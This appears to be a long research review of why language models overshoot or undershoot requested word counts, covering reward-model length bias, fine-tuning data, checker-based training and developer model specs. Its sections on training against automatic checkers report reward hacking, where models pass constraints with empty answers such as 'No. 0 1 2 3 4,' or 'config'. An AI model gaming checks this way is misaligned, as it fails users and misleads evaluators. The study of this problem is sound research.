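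The oldest of the five reward models did no better than chance when the answers were similar in length, but it usually chose the correct answer when that answer was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. On a broader benchmark, however, one of these newer models still tended to score longer answers higher. The correlation between length and score was 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the oldest model. A reward model can therefore push answers to be longer or shorter, depending on the task.

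People's own preferences still favour length. Ferrara and colleagues analysed 30,847 judgements by 227 annotators. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, annotators chose the longer one about 73% of the time. Training on these judgements with DPO raised the average answer from 289 to 385 tokens in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and from 310 to 378 in one with 8 billion. The second increase is about 51 words, enough to break many limits. However, the researchers measured ordinary answers, and a model that writes more by default might still obey a limit when given one.

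### When extra words are worth having

A preference for longer answers isn't necessarily a mistake. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) conclude that length helps mainly because longer answers usually contain more information. When they had GPT-4 compare different versions of its own answers, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. But answers lost more often than they won when they were copied three times or filled with broad, unrelated details. Length still accounted for part of DPO's apparent benefit, which shrank when the judge compared answers of similar length.

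Simply penalising length can remove information that users need. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a reward that fell as the answer got longer. Under the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, and accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. The model's average confidence in its answers rose from 80% to 84%. The same training without a length penalty neither lowered accuracy nor raised confidence. One likely reason for the higher confidence is that expressing doubt takes words, so a length penalty discourages it.

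These findings weaken the claim that judges like length for its own sake, but answer A in the example is still at a disadvantage. Answer B contains real information, so a judge that rewards information will prefer it unless the judge also enforces the limit. Whether or not the judge has a length bias, the problem for word limits is that the score leaves them out. Ordinary preference data does little to correct this. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reports that the datasets developers have released contain few length instructions.

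### Stopping where the examples stopped

Supervised fine-tuning can also affect length, because the model learns to imitate the answers it is trained on. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eight models for articles of 1,000 to 30,000 words and found that none wrote much more than 2,000. They argued that the longest answers in the fine-tuning data limit how long a model's own answers can be, even though pretraining included much longer texts.

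To test whether the length of training answers limits how much a model writes, researchers fine-tuned GLM-4-9B, a small open model, on three versions of the same chat data. They removed answers longer than 500 words from the first version, 1,000 from the second and 2,000 from the third. The resulting models wrote at most about 600, 900 and 1,800 words, respectively. A plausible reason is that the end-of-answer token always came before the cutoff in the training examples, so the models never learned to delay it further.

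This is good evidence that the examples influence length, but the longest example isn't a strict limit, since the first model wrote about 600 words after training on no answers above 500. Removing long answers also removed 28% of that model's training data, including whatever kinds of task needed long answers.

Bai and colleagues then added 6,000 examples of 2,000 to 32,000 words, which raised the model's maximum output to between 10,000 and 20,000 words. Its length score on requests for more than 4,000 words rose from 0 to 80 out of 100. The score stayed at 84 on requests for fewer than 500 words and fell slightly, from 78 to 76, on requests for 500 to 2,000 words.

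Long examples were not enough by themselves. When the researchers instead used 6,000 long texts from pretraining data, with instructions a model had written to fit them, the score for the longest requests stayed at 0. They blame messy web text and instructions unlike those of real users. Answers of more than 2,000 words are also rare in ordinary fine-tuning data, making up about 0.1% of chat examples according to *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs with High Quality Data* (2024).

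GPT-4o already had most of the ability needed to write a long article. Bai and colleagues had it plan an article paragraph by paragraph, with a word count for each, and then write the paragraphs one at a time. This raised its output from about 2,000 words to about 20,000. Software prompted the model for each new paragraph, so it no longer had to continue on its own. The 2,000-word ceiling no longer holds, since o3-mini wrote more than 7,000 words on average when asked for at least 8,192.

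### Too long for short limits, too short for long ones

A preference for detail should make models exceed short limits, because extra words are likely to improve the score. A shortage of long examples should make them write too little when the target is long. Preference training may not correct this shortfall, even with a judge that favors longer answers, because it can only reinforce answers that a person or model has written, and those may not include any of, say, 8,000 words.

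Together, the two pressures would draw answers towards a usual length. Suppose a model usually writes 300 words and shifts every requested length a fifth of the way towards that number. It would write 140 words when asked for 100, 860 when asked for 1,000, and about 6,600 when asked for 8,192. *LIFEBENCH* found the same pattern of overshooting short targets and undershooting long ones, but misjudging length could also produce it, as the models' own estimates suggested. Researchers could try to separate the explanations by changing a model's usual length without teaching it about limits, then checking whether its errors change.

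A model's usual answer length seems to affect how often it breaks a length limit. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, by researchers at Meta and New York University, comes close to testing this. The researchers gave each of 802 requests a maximum length, set by the shortest of three strong models' ordinary answers. Ordinary preference training shortened Llama 2 70B Chat's usual answers from 296 to 218 words, and the share of its answers that broke the limit fell from 28% to 15%. The same training hardly changed the usual length of Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers, and the model still broke the limit 7% of the time.

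It doesn't explain the differences between models, though. GPT-4 Turbo usually wrote 277 words, fewer than Llama 3 8B Instruct's 303, but broke 49% of the limits. When given a limit, the Llama model averaged 145 words and GPT-4 Turbo 187. A much weaker model could therefore obey most of these limits by writing less than they allowed, so it's hard to blame GPT-4 Turbo's violations on a lack of ability. GPT-4 Turbo may have given more weight to the content than to the limit.

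### Making the longer answer lose

The same researchers changed the preference data so that an answer that broke the word limit lost to one that kept it. Their method, length-instruction fine-tuning, started with 3,200 pairs of human-written answers. They discarded pairs whose lengths were within 10 words of each other and made two new versions of each remaining pair, with different word limits.

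Suppose the preferred answer has 180 words and the other has 120. Under a 190-word limit, both answers comply, so the 180-word answer is still preferred. Under a 150-word limit, it is too long, so the 120-word answer is preferred instead. If the shorter answer was originally preferred, it stays preferred under both limits. The longer answer was originally preferred in 1,894 of the 2,977 usable pairs (64%), so ordinary training on this data would also have favoured longer answers.

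The researchers trained four models with DPO, either on the original pairs alone or with the new pairs added. The table shows how often the models then exceeded an upper limit.

| Model | Before this training | Original pairs only | With length limits added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Base | 62.6% | 65.8% | 7.1% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 28.2% | 15.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 71.6% | 58.1% | 6.1% |
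| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 7.0% | 7.1% | 3.1% |

The models learned to shorten their answers when the prompt asked for it, rather than to write less in general. When the prompt set no limit, Llama 2 70B Base averaged 220 words after training with limits and 211 after training on the original pairs.

The effect also carried over to much tighter limits, as the training-incentive explanation predicts. When the researchers cut every limit to a tenth of its original length, nearly all were below 50 words, a range that was rare in the training data. The model trained with limits still broke fewer than 10% of them, while the one trained on the original pairs broke almost all. But the tests covered only upper limits and used the same wording as the training data, so they don't show that the models could count.

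Training with limits also raised Llama 2 70B Base's win rate against a strong baseline from 4.6% to 13.6%. Most of that gain came from meeting the limit more often, because an answer that broke it lost automatically. Among answers that met the limit, the win rate was 13.5% after ordinary training and 14.6% after training with limits, so shortening the answers apparently didn't make them worse.

### Rewarding closeness to an exact length

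*LARFT* (March 2026) tackled exact targets, where leaving a margin doesn't help. Its training set has 8,732 requests in English and Chinese for between 10 and 4,000 words. The reward for an answer of *L* words to a request for *c* words is

max(0, 1 − |*L* − *c*|/*c*).

For a 100-word target, answers of 112 and 88 words both score 0.88, and an answer of 200 words or more scores 0. The model writes four answers to each request, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The method divides each answer's advantage by the spread of scores in its group, so a small improvement in accuracy still affects training when all four answers are close to the target.

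The full method also trains the model to say how many words its own finished answers contain. An answer that missed its target length is still useful for this, because a program can count its words exactly. Counting practice has the most weight early in training and fades out by the end.

The researchers trained four small open models and tested them on the *LIFEBENCH* requests for fewer than 4,000 words. The table shows their average length scores out of 100.

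| Model | Before training | Fine-tuned on examples | Length reward only | Length reward and counting practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.0 | 26.9 | 54.1 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 | 30.1 | 70.9 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.9 | 29.0 | 64.0 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9 | 42.6 | 67.4 | 77.5 |

The length reward alone produced about two-thirds of the full method's gain. Imitating answers of the right length made every model worse, even though the requests were the same. The researchers suggest that long examples dominated this training and that the models never saw answers of the wrong length to avoid. Imitation may also give the stopping point little weight because the end-of-answer token is only one of many tokens in each example.

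*LARFT* reports an average improvement of 20.92 points across three length tests, but this figure mixes units. Two of the tests give scores out of 100, while the third measures the average error in words. Scores rose by 27.4 and 22.7 points on the first two, and the average error fell by 12.7 words on the third.

Scores on four general benchmarks fell by only 1.45 points on average, but the losses were uneven. Llama-3.1-8B's score on school mathematics problems fell from 82.5 to 74.5. Its score on IFEval, the benchmark of checkable constraints, fell from 85.9 to 73.4 with the length reward alone, but by only 4.5 points with counting practice. Training that makes a model better at meeting word counts can therefore make it worse at following other instructions.

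Counting practice alone hardly affected compliance. Llama-3.2-3B's length score went from 40.9 to 40.7, and Qwen2.5-3B's from 46.0 to 46.8. But models that had this practice before training with the length reward scored 3.93 points higher on average than those trained with the reward alone. Doing both at the same time added another 2.95 points. Together, these gains are smaller than the 9.5-point difference in the main *LIFEBENCH* results, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

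The researchers see this as a gap between having information about length and using it, which fits the earlier evidence of models that represented a count but didn't use it. Information about the length of a finished text may also be of little use to a model that has to choose where to stop while writing.

### What fast improvement shows about ability

Training reduced the models' large length errors without changing their layers or tokenizers, and they still wrote in one pass. These gains rule out a fixed architectural barrier to approximate length control, at least up to 4,000 words.

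It is harder to say whether training brought out an ability the model already had or created a new one. The results for upper limits point more towards an existing ability, because training on about 6,000 new pairs cut violations from 66% to 7% and also helped with limits that were rare in training. But that ability may only be writing briefly enough to stay well under the limit.

*LARFT* provides weaker evidence that training brings out an ability the model already had. Three passes through 8,732 requests, with four answers each, gave a model about 105,000 scored attempts, enough to learn something new. The test targets were also within the range of lengths used in training, so the results can't show whether the skill carries over to longer texts. Counting practice helped, which suggests that the models lacked some of the counting ability they needed, although the practice may instead have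 helped them use a count they already had.

After training, Qwen2.5-7B, the most accurate of the four models, still missed its targets by 10.8% on average, or about 11 words on a 100-word request. This training rewarded only getting closer to the target, so a reward for longer answers can't explain those misses. More training might reduce them further, but they are better evidence of a capability gap in small models writing in one pass than the larger errors before training.

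## Training against automatic checkers

*LARFT* rewarded models for coming close to a requested number of words, but most training with automatic checks covers many kinds of rule at once, from bullet counts to banned words. Models trained this way get much better at passing the checks, but not always at following instructions, because they may learn shortcuts like the empty code blocks in Vasileva's tests.

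### From benchmark to reward

Much of this training builds on IFEval, the benchmark that several of the experiments above used. Human graders are slow and expensive, and model judges make mistakes, so Zhou, Lu and colleagues limited the benchmark to 25 types of instruction that a short program can check (*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, 2023). Nearly half of these types set a number, such as how many paragraphs to write or how often a word must appear. Bullet points have exact targets, while word limits use "at least", "around" or "at most".

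The researchers added one to three of these instructions to each prompt. They also had a language model reword the prompts, so that a model couldn't do well by handling only one phrasing.

Strict scoring applies the program to the answer as written. Loose scoring also checks the answer without its first line, its last line or the asterisks that mark bold text, and accepts it if any version passes. This prevents an opening such as "Sure, here it is:" from causing a failure, but it can also pass an answer that is too long if removing the first line brings it under the limit. Under strict scoring in 2023, GPT-4 followed every instruction in 77% of prompts, and PaLM 2 S, a small Google model, in 43%.

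Some of the limits are too loose to test length control. One prompt, about who built the first artificial ice rink, requires an answer of fewer than 487 words. The sample answer gives the name, place and year in 11 words.

*Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training assistants, used checks like these as rewards. Others followed, and *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes a public training set of 56,339 prompts whose constraints all come from IFEval's 25 types. Its researchers wanted this overlap so that they could study rewards without any mismatch between training and testing. But when a developer trains a model on the same types, a high IFEval score mostly shows how well the model follows rules it has practised.

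Like *LARFT*, this training often compares several answers to the same prompt, so the model learns nothing when they all get the same score. Pass-or-fail rewards make this a particular problem for exact word counts. If a model hits the target 2% of the time, all 16 attempts at a prompt will miss 72% of the time (0.98^16). *LARFT* avoided this by giving partial credit.

### Constraints the models hadn't practised

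By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that models had learned IFEval's 25 types of constraint instead of a general skill. They tested this with IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint, most of them attached to real users' requests. One constraint requires exactly N numbers in the response, and another requires two statements for every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench.

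Unfamiliarity can't explain the whole drop, because many of the new constraints are also harder. Writing only in words whose lengths are prime numbers, for example, would be difficult for anyone.

The training experiments separate the two causes better. Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B, a small open model, on IFEval's constraints but with different numbers from those in the test, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. It consistently scored lower than a model trained on the test's own range, so part of what it had learned was tied to particular numbers. A model trained on a wider range that included the test's numbers did as well as the one trained on the test's range, or better.

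Leaving all the length constraints, or all the keyword constraints, out of training also lowered IFEval scores more than leaving out other categories. Training on capitalization and format constraints evidently doesn't teach a model to control length.

Training on more types of constraint helped models follow new types, and so did combining several constraints in one training prompt. Training prompts with up to five or six constraints worked better than those with fewer, although IFBench never uses more than two at once. Reinforcement learning beat direct preference optimisation on the same prompts, by 10 points on IFEval but only 1.3 on IFBench.

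The table shows Tulu 3 8B's scores before and after the full training, which used IFEval's constraints and 29 new ones that don't appear in IFBench.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, all constraints | 81.1% | 92.2% |
| IFEval, length | 68.6% | 89.3% |
| IFBench, all constraints | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| IFBench, counts | 45.3% | 53.1% |
| IFBench, formats | 35.2% | 64.3% |
| IFBench, sentences | 13.3% | 36.7% |
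| IFBench, words | 7.0% | 48.1% |

The skill carries over somewhat, but least to counts. The largest gain was on constraints that apply to individual words, such as a ban on repeating any word too often. A very short answer meets many of these automatically.

### Current scores

Scores on IFBench have risen a great deal since then. Ai2 (2026), the institute that created the benchmark, reported in May that xAI's Grok 4.20 led with 82.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 77.1% and GPT-5.5 75.9%, but Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* listed Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3, both with 82.9%.

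In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench from its overall index of model ability because the benchmark no longer distinguished leading models well enough. But in May, the gap between Grok and Claude on IFBench was still more than 24 points. Claude Opus 4.7 was also near the top of the overall index, so general weakness does not explain its low score.

### "No. 0 1 2 3 4,"

IFBench's programs don't check whether an answer addresses the request. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) had leading models answer the same requests with and without the added constraint. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then rated how well each answer served the request itself on a scale from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the three ratings.

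One constraint was to include exactly five numbers. Without it, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a full explanation that scored 9.33. With it, the model's whole answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but scored 2.00. The model could count to five, but it left out the explanation, which could have contained five numbers.

All the models in this comparison did well on the requests alone and worse when constraints were added. The drop was largest for the models that passed the most checks, and models with higher pass rates tended to have lower quality overall. Some loss of quality is unavoidable with constraints such as writing a tiramisu recipe without repeating a word. The judges also rated answers against the request alone, so they may have marked an answer down for an oddity that the constraint required.

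Training against the checker seems to make answers worse. Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of models from the open OLMo 3 family. In every pair, the version with reinforcement learning met more constraints than the version before it but gave worse answers. That training also covered other tasks, so the checker may not be the only cause.

The researchers trained small models themselves to isolate the checker's effect, using 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. The models were Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without reasoning, and a version of Tulu 3 8B. On average, training on the checker's reward alone raised the share of IFBench prompts passed from 26.98% to 44.93%, but the average quality rating given by GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 4.51 to 2.96. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

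Answer ratings fell by 1.26 points even on prompts where the model passed the check both before and after training. In one of these prompts, a user asked what a piece of code did and told the model not to repeat any word more than a few times. The model gave a short, accurate explanation before training and only the word "config" afterward.

### What the checker leaves out

Yoon and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. Let *x* be the request, *c* the constraint and *y* an answer. The probability of that answer, given both the request and the constraint, is

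*p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) = *p*(*c* | *y*, *x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*(*c* | *x*).

The denominator is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect which answer is best. Taking logarithms leaves two terms to maximise:

log *p*(*c* | *y*, *x*) + log *p*(*y* | *x*).

The term on the left concerns whether the answer meets the constraint, which a program can check. The other term, *p*(*y* | *x*), is how likely the answer would be as a response to the request alone, and the checker's reward leaves it out. The answer "No. 0 1 2 3 4" satisfies the constraint, as does a full explanation with five numbers, so both earn the same reward. Only *p*(*y* | *x*) distinguishes them, because hardly anyone would answer a request for an explanation with a row of digits.

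The usual penalty for moving away from the original model should partly make up for the missing term, since the original model would rarely give such an answer. Yoon and colleagues used a very weak penalty, with a strength of 0.001. When they raised it to 0.05, Qwen3-1.7B kept its original quality but lost nearly all of the improvement, passing 23.0% of prompts compared with 22.2% before training.

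### Rewarding a range of likelihoods

An obvious remedy is to add the missing term to the reward. The researchers estimated it as the average log probability that the original model gave the answer's tokens, given only the request. But a model can raise this average by repeating itself, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. Qwen3-1.7B did this when they rewarded likelihood directly. Its answers became more than three times as long, and their quality fell below that of answers from checker-only training.

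Their solution, called CALIF, rewards likelihood only within a range. Before training, the model answers the request once with the constraint and once without it. The likelihood of the constrained answer sets the lower bound, and the likelihood of the unconstrained answer sets the upper bound. The original model computes both likelihoods given only the request, without the constraint.

Suppose the bounds are −2.0 and −1.0, and the prompt has one constraint. An answer that passes the check then earns:

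- 1 if its likelihood is −5.0, because it may be ignoring the request
- 1.1 if its likelihood is −1.5, which is within the range
- 0 if its likelihood is −0.5, because it may be padding itself with predictable text.

An empty answer that passes the check still earns 1, more than a good answer that fails, which earns 0. The small bonus matters only when the model has several passing answers to choose from.

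Across the five settings, CALIF raised the pass rate from 26.98% to 34.64% and quality slightly, to 4.59. That gain in pass rate was less than half of the gain from training on the checker alone. Some of the difference would have been empty passes like "config", but the results don't show how much.

The table gives the results of different rewards for Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning.

| Reward | Prompts passed | Quality | Average log-likelihood | Tokens per answer |
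|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Checker only | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Checker plus direct likelihood | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| Range without lower bound | 43.0% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| Range without upper bound | 30.7% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| Full range | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

A log-likelihood of −1.50 corresponds to a typical probability of 22% per token, and −5.91 to 0.3%. After checker-only training, the model wrote answers that it would previously have been very unlikely to give to the same request.

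### How far to trust the quality ratings

The quality scores come from model judges, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol in the training experiments. That judge was told to assess depth and creativity, which could favour longer answers. This could bias the scores against checker-only training, which made answers much shorter. But the longest answers in the table got the lowest rating, so the judge was not simply rewarding length. Some poor answers are also obvious without a judge, such as "config" as an explanation of a piece of code.

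Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDECORATOR*, found the same problem without using a judge to detect it. They wrote trap instructions that invite a shortcut, and simple programs to detect when a model takes it. One trap asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, and the shortcut is to put the word "title" in the brackets. Others catch lists of dummy items or a word count reached by repeating a single letter. When a model's reward came only from scripts, it took the shortcut on as many as 66% of the traps at one point in training. The rate for ordinary requests is probably much lower, since the researchers designed the traps to elicit shortcuts.

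They then added a check in which a model judged whether each answer served the user's intent, and required answers to pass it as well as the other checks. They report that this cut the rate from 14.5% to 7.6%. Training without the intent check produced a higher IFEval score, 90.0% compared with 87.4% for their best model with it, but also more shortcuts.

Pyatkin and colleagues also saw this problem. One of their models was asked to solve a problem about flower prices in at least 972 words and include certain keywords, but it repeated the keywords over and over without solving anything. To fix this, they raised the reward for a passing answer if a preference-trained reward model also scored it highly, and lowered it otherwise. On AlpacaEval 2, where a model judge compares answers to ordinary requests, checker-only training had cut Tulu 3 8B's win rate from 33.5% to 21.3%. With the combined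 reward, the win rate was 31.6%.

The paper describes the drawback as slightly lower instruction following, but the IFBench score fell from 44.6% to 30%, erasing most of the gain over the original 25.5%. The comparison is rough because the number of training steps may have differed, but the drop resembles the trade-off in CALIF.

Developers now often combine the two kinds of reward. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training with both programs and judges and reports a gain of 24.7% on IFBench. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses programs to check mechanical conditions such as paragraph counts and forbidden words.

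### Whether a pass shows obedience

"Config" met the constraint but failed the specification as a whole. Passing a checker therefore shows only that the text has the property the checker tests for, and the model may have ignored everything else the user asked for.

If checker training taught models a general habit of doing what the user asks, they should also improve on rules that no program can check. Yoon and colleagues tested this on three benchmarks that grade answers against written criteria, using nine measures for each of the five model settings. Checker-only training improved 14 of the 45 results, while CALIF improved 40.

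The 14 improvements were unevenly spread. Qwen3-4B with reasoning improved on six of its nine measures, while Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning improved on none. On one of the benchmarks, scores for output format, the kind of rule the models had practised, rose in four of the five settings. Scores for other kinds of rule mostly fell, and those for meaning and usefulness fell in all five.

In *VERIF*, Peng and colleagues compared training on different parts of the same instructions. Programs checked length, format and keywords, while a model judged style and content. The table shows the results for a small Tulu 3 model on IFEval and on CFBench, which covers a much wider range of constraints.

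| What the reward covered | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4 | 63 |
| Only constraints a program can check | 74.7 | 59 |
| Only constraints that need a judge | 76.2 | 73 |
| Both | 84.5 | 72 |

Training on the judged constraints alone also improved performance on the checkable ones, by slightly more than training on the checkable ones directly. Training on the checkable constraints alone didn't improve performance on the judged ones. One likely reason is that about 78% of the constraints in the training data needed a judge. A model rewarded only by programs could ignore most of the constraints in each prompt without losing reward, and may have learned to do so.

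*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) also found good transfer from broader grading. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on single requests with criteria written by experts, typically 19 per request. The model then gained 8.4 and 10.1 percentage points on two outside benchmarks, and improved most on conversations, where it has to remember earlier instructions. The researchers suggest that keeping track of many demands is one skill, whether the demands arrive together or over several turns, but they haven't tested this.

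A simple program can't check safety rules either. In *Tulu 3*, the final training stage used automatically checked rewards, and the average safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 89.0 to 88.3 for the 70-billion-parameter model. The safety tests measure whether a model refuses the right requests, which is only loosely related to following a user's constraints. The results don't show that practice with checkable rules made the models more careful about safety.

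### Whether a missed number predicts other disobedience

When an assistant writes 112 words instead of 100, that is probably weak evidence that it also ignored an instruction that is harder to check, such as one to leave out legal advice. A model that trails another on one test of constraints can lead it on a different test, which would be surprising if misses reflected a general disregard for instructions. On IFBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 20 points higher than Claude Opus 4.7. In Vasileva's tests with eight constraints, Claude Opus 4.7 met more than twice as many as Gemini 3.1 Pro, although missing answer tags and unequal token allowances explain some of that difference. If results on one set of checkable rules predict results on another this poorly, they are unlikely to predict much about how a model follows rules that need judgement.

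Wording also complicates the prediction. Zhan and colleagues point out that rephrasing a limit can change whether the same model meets it, yet benchmarks commonly express each constraint through one fixed template. A model may therefore miss a limit because it handles that phrasing badly, rather than because it disregards the request.

A few studies do correlate different kinds of compliance. Yoon and colleagues compared leading models and found, contrary to the prediction, that those that missed more constraints tended to answer the request better. Pyatkin and colleagues looked at four models separately and found that the correlation between constraint accuracy and judged quality varied, from most positive in Tulu 3 70B to most negative in Qwen2.5-72B. But quality isn't the same as obeying a particular rule, and a hard constraint can lower quality even when the model attempts both.

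*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) measures how compliance with one constraint correlates with compliance with another inside each model. Its strongest example is a correlation of 0.87 in DeepSeek-R1 between having a clear purpose and using unambiguous language. This is unsurprising because the two demands overlap so much. The constraints in Vasileva's test were more varied, and failures on pairs of them correlated only weakly.

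A miss is also stronger evidence of carelessness when the limit is easy to meet. Suppose a careful model, writing without tools, hits exactly 100 words 20% of the time and a careless one 10%. If a user initially thinks the two are equally likely, a miss raises the probability that the model is careless only from 50% to 53%. But if the request is for three paragraphs, which the careful model delivers 99% of the time and the careless one 80%, a miss raises that probability to 95%. These rates are invented, but whenever a limit is so hard that even a careful model usually misses it, a miss is weak evidence of carelessness.

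A model that often misses paragraph limits may still be careful about legal advice, and none of these studies tests that directly. Researchers could give a model the same prompt many times, with an easy count requirement and a rule that only a person can judge, and see whether the answers that miss the count also break the rule more often. If the prompts varied, the harder ones could cause both failures and make them look like a general habit.

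## What developers specify and what users report

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Each document describes how the company's models should behave, and the company uses it in training. OpenAI's rules require the model to follow a requested length or be open about not being able to. If a model answers a request for exactly 100 words with 112 words, without saying so, it is therefore not doing what OpenAI intended.

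The phrase "respecting length limits" has been in the Model Spec since its first draft, which OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* presented in 2024. In the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), the section with this heading is mainly about output-token caps and wasted text. None of its examples involves a requested word count; they are a long list of dates, a file too long for one message and a follow-up question about code.

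A user's word limit comes under the general rule to follow all applicable instructions. The model may set an instruction aside if it conflicts with a higher-ranking one, a later message replaces it, the user seems to have made a mistake, or the model can't carry it out, but not simply to give a longer answer.

### The letter and spirit of a number

OpenAI also tells its models to consider an instruction's intent as well as its wording. The forum user's image generator had a 43-word limit, so a 41-word reply served the purpose even though it didn't follow the instruction's wording. A model that knew about the generator could reasonably offer 41 words and point out that they fit.

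When the user's intent is unclear, OpenAI asks for an answer that works under several readings, or a safe guess with its assumptions stated. If the request is "summarise in 100 words", an answer of exactly 100 words works whether the user meant exactly, at most, at least or about 100. Ambiguity about the type of limit therefore can't justify 112 words, although the user's counting rule can still matter.

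OpenAI has updated the Model Spec several times since October 2025, most recently on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models must increasingly "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" while remaining faithful to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against two opposite errors. A model that follows instructions "only literally" fails in cases the user didn't anticipate, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces the user's judgement with its own. DeepSeek's response, "No. 0 1 2 3 4," is an example of the literal error. A model would make the opposite error if it decided an extra detail was worth twelve more words and didn't mention it.

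The new version also covers the use of memories and earlier conversations. As Mowshowitz summarises it, the model should adapt to what it knows about a user without overriding the details of a request. So if a user asks for 100 words, the model shouldn't write 150 because of a saved preference for thorough answers.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Relying on character leaves more to the model's judgement, but both approaches should usually lead to the same result for a word limit, since a conscientious writer asked for exactly 100 words would try to write exactly that many.

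These documents are good evidence of what developers want but much weaker evidence of what training rewards. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. In March, Guo and Wolfe (2026) introduced tests that measure how well the models follow it. A general rule to follow instructions doesn't make training sensitive to a response that runs twelve words over its limit unless something in training counts the words, as the automatic checkers do.

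The October 2025 version also made a distinction close to the one between a training incentive and a capability gap. OpenAI listed "misaligned goals", where the model pursues the wrong objective, separately from "execution errors", where it may understand the task but makes mistakes. A model that favors detail over the limit has a slightly wrong objective, while one that miscounts makes an execution error. The latest version groups both under failures that originate with the model. Mowshowitz would have kept them separate, and the distinction is useful for word limits because a word counter helps with miscounting but may not help with a wrong objective.

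### Admitting a miss

OpenAI wants the model to be explicit when it can't fulfil an instruction, and then to follow the remaining instructions. For a word limit, that could mean writing a summary and adding that the length is approximate. OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

A model can report a missed limit only if it has detected the miss, and the word counts that models reported in *LIFEBENCH* suggest that many misses go undetected. The model could still state that it hasn't counted, or count with code if it has a tool for that. OpenAI discourages excessive hedging and disclaimers, which might make such notes less common, although one short note about length is hardly excessive.

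One of OpenAI's own examples contains a small numerical error. A user asks for a list of all the Monday-to-Sunday weeks between November 27, 2023 and May 4, 2024. The answer that OpenAI marks as compliant notes that the last week ends a day after the requested period, which is a good way to disclose a small departure. But it gives that week as "Mon 4/28 - Sun 5/5", which is eight days. April 28, 2024 was a Sunday, so the week should start on April 29. A short program would catch the mistake, but the people who wrote and reviewed the example apparently missed it. Although this is only one example, people who compare answers for preference training could overlook twelve extra words just as easily.

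### When a hidden instruction outranks the user's number

A model may also miss a user's numerical limit because it is following someone else's instruction. OpenAI ranks instructions in a "chain of command". Its own fixed rules come first, followed by its system-level instructions, the application developer's instructions, the user's, and finally guidelines, which are defaults that even the context of a request can override. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that when instructions conflict, the model should prioritize the letter and spirit of the higher-ranking one.

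Suppose a developer instructs a shop's assistant to keep every reply under 60 words, and a customer asks it to summarize the returns policy in exactly 100 words. The assistant should write fewer than 60. The customer, who usually can't see the developer's instruction, gets 58 words and concludes that the assistant can't count or ignored the request. A verifier that checks for 100 words would also record a failure.

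The table applies OpenAI's ranking to this and some other defaults that could compete with a request for exactly 100 words.

| Competing instruction | Source | What the model should write |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid redundant text | OpenAI guideline | 100 words |
| "Be concise" | Developer | 100 words, without padding |
| "Keep every reply under 60 words" | Developer | Fewer than 60 words |
| "Always answer in 50 words" | Earlier message from the same user | 100 words, if the new request replaces the old one |

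"Be concise" is the case most likely to cause trouble. A 100-word summary can be concise, but a model could treat the instruction as conflicting with the user's number and write 80 words. This would look like poor counting to anyone who couldn't see both instructions.

OpenAI's guidance is less clear on whether the model should tell the customer that another instruction prevented a 100-word answer. OpenAI says the model should typically ignore instructions that a higher-ranking one overrides, and its rule about being explicit includes a caveat about confidential information. In one of its examples, a store's assistant has been told to steer customers away from rival products. It declines to sell one and offers the store's own instead, without mentioning the instruction.

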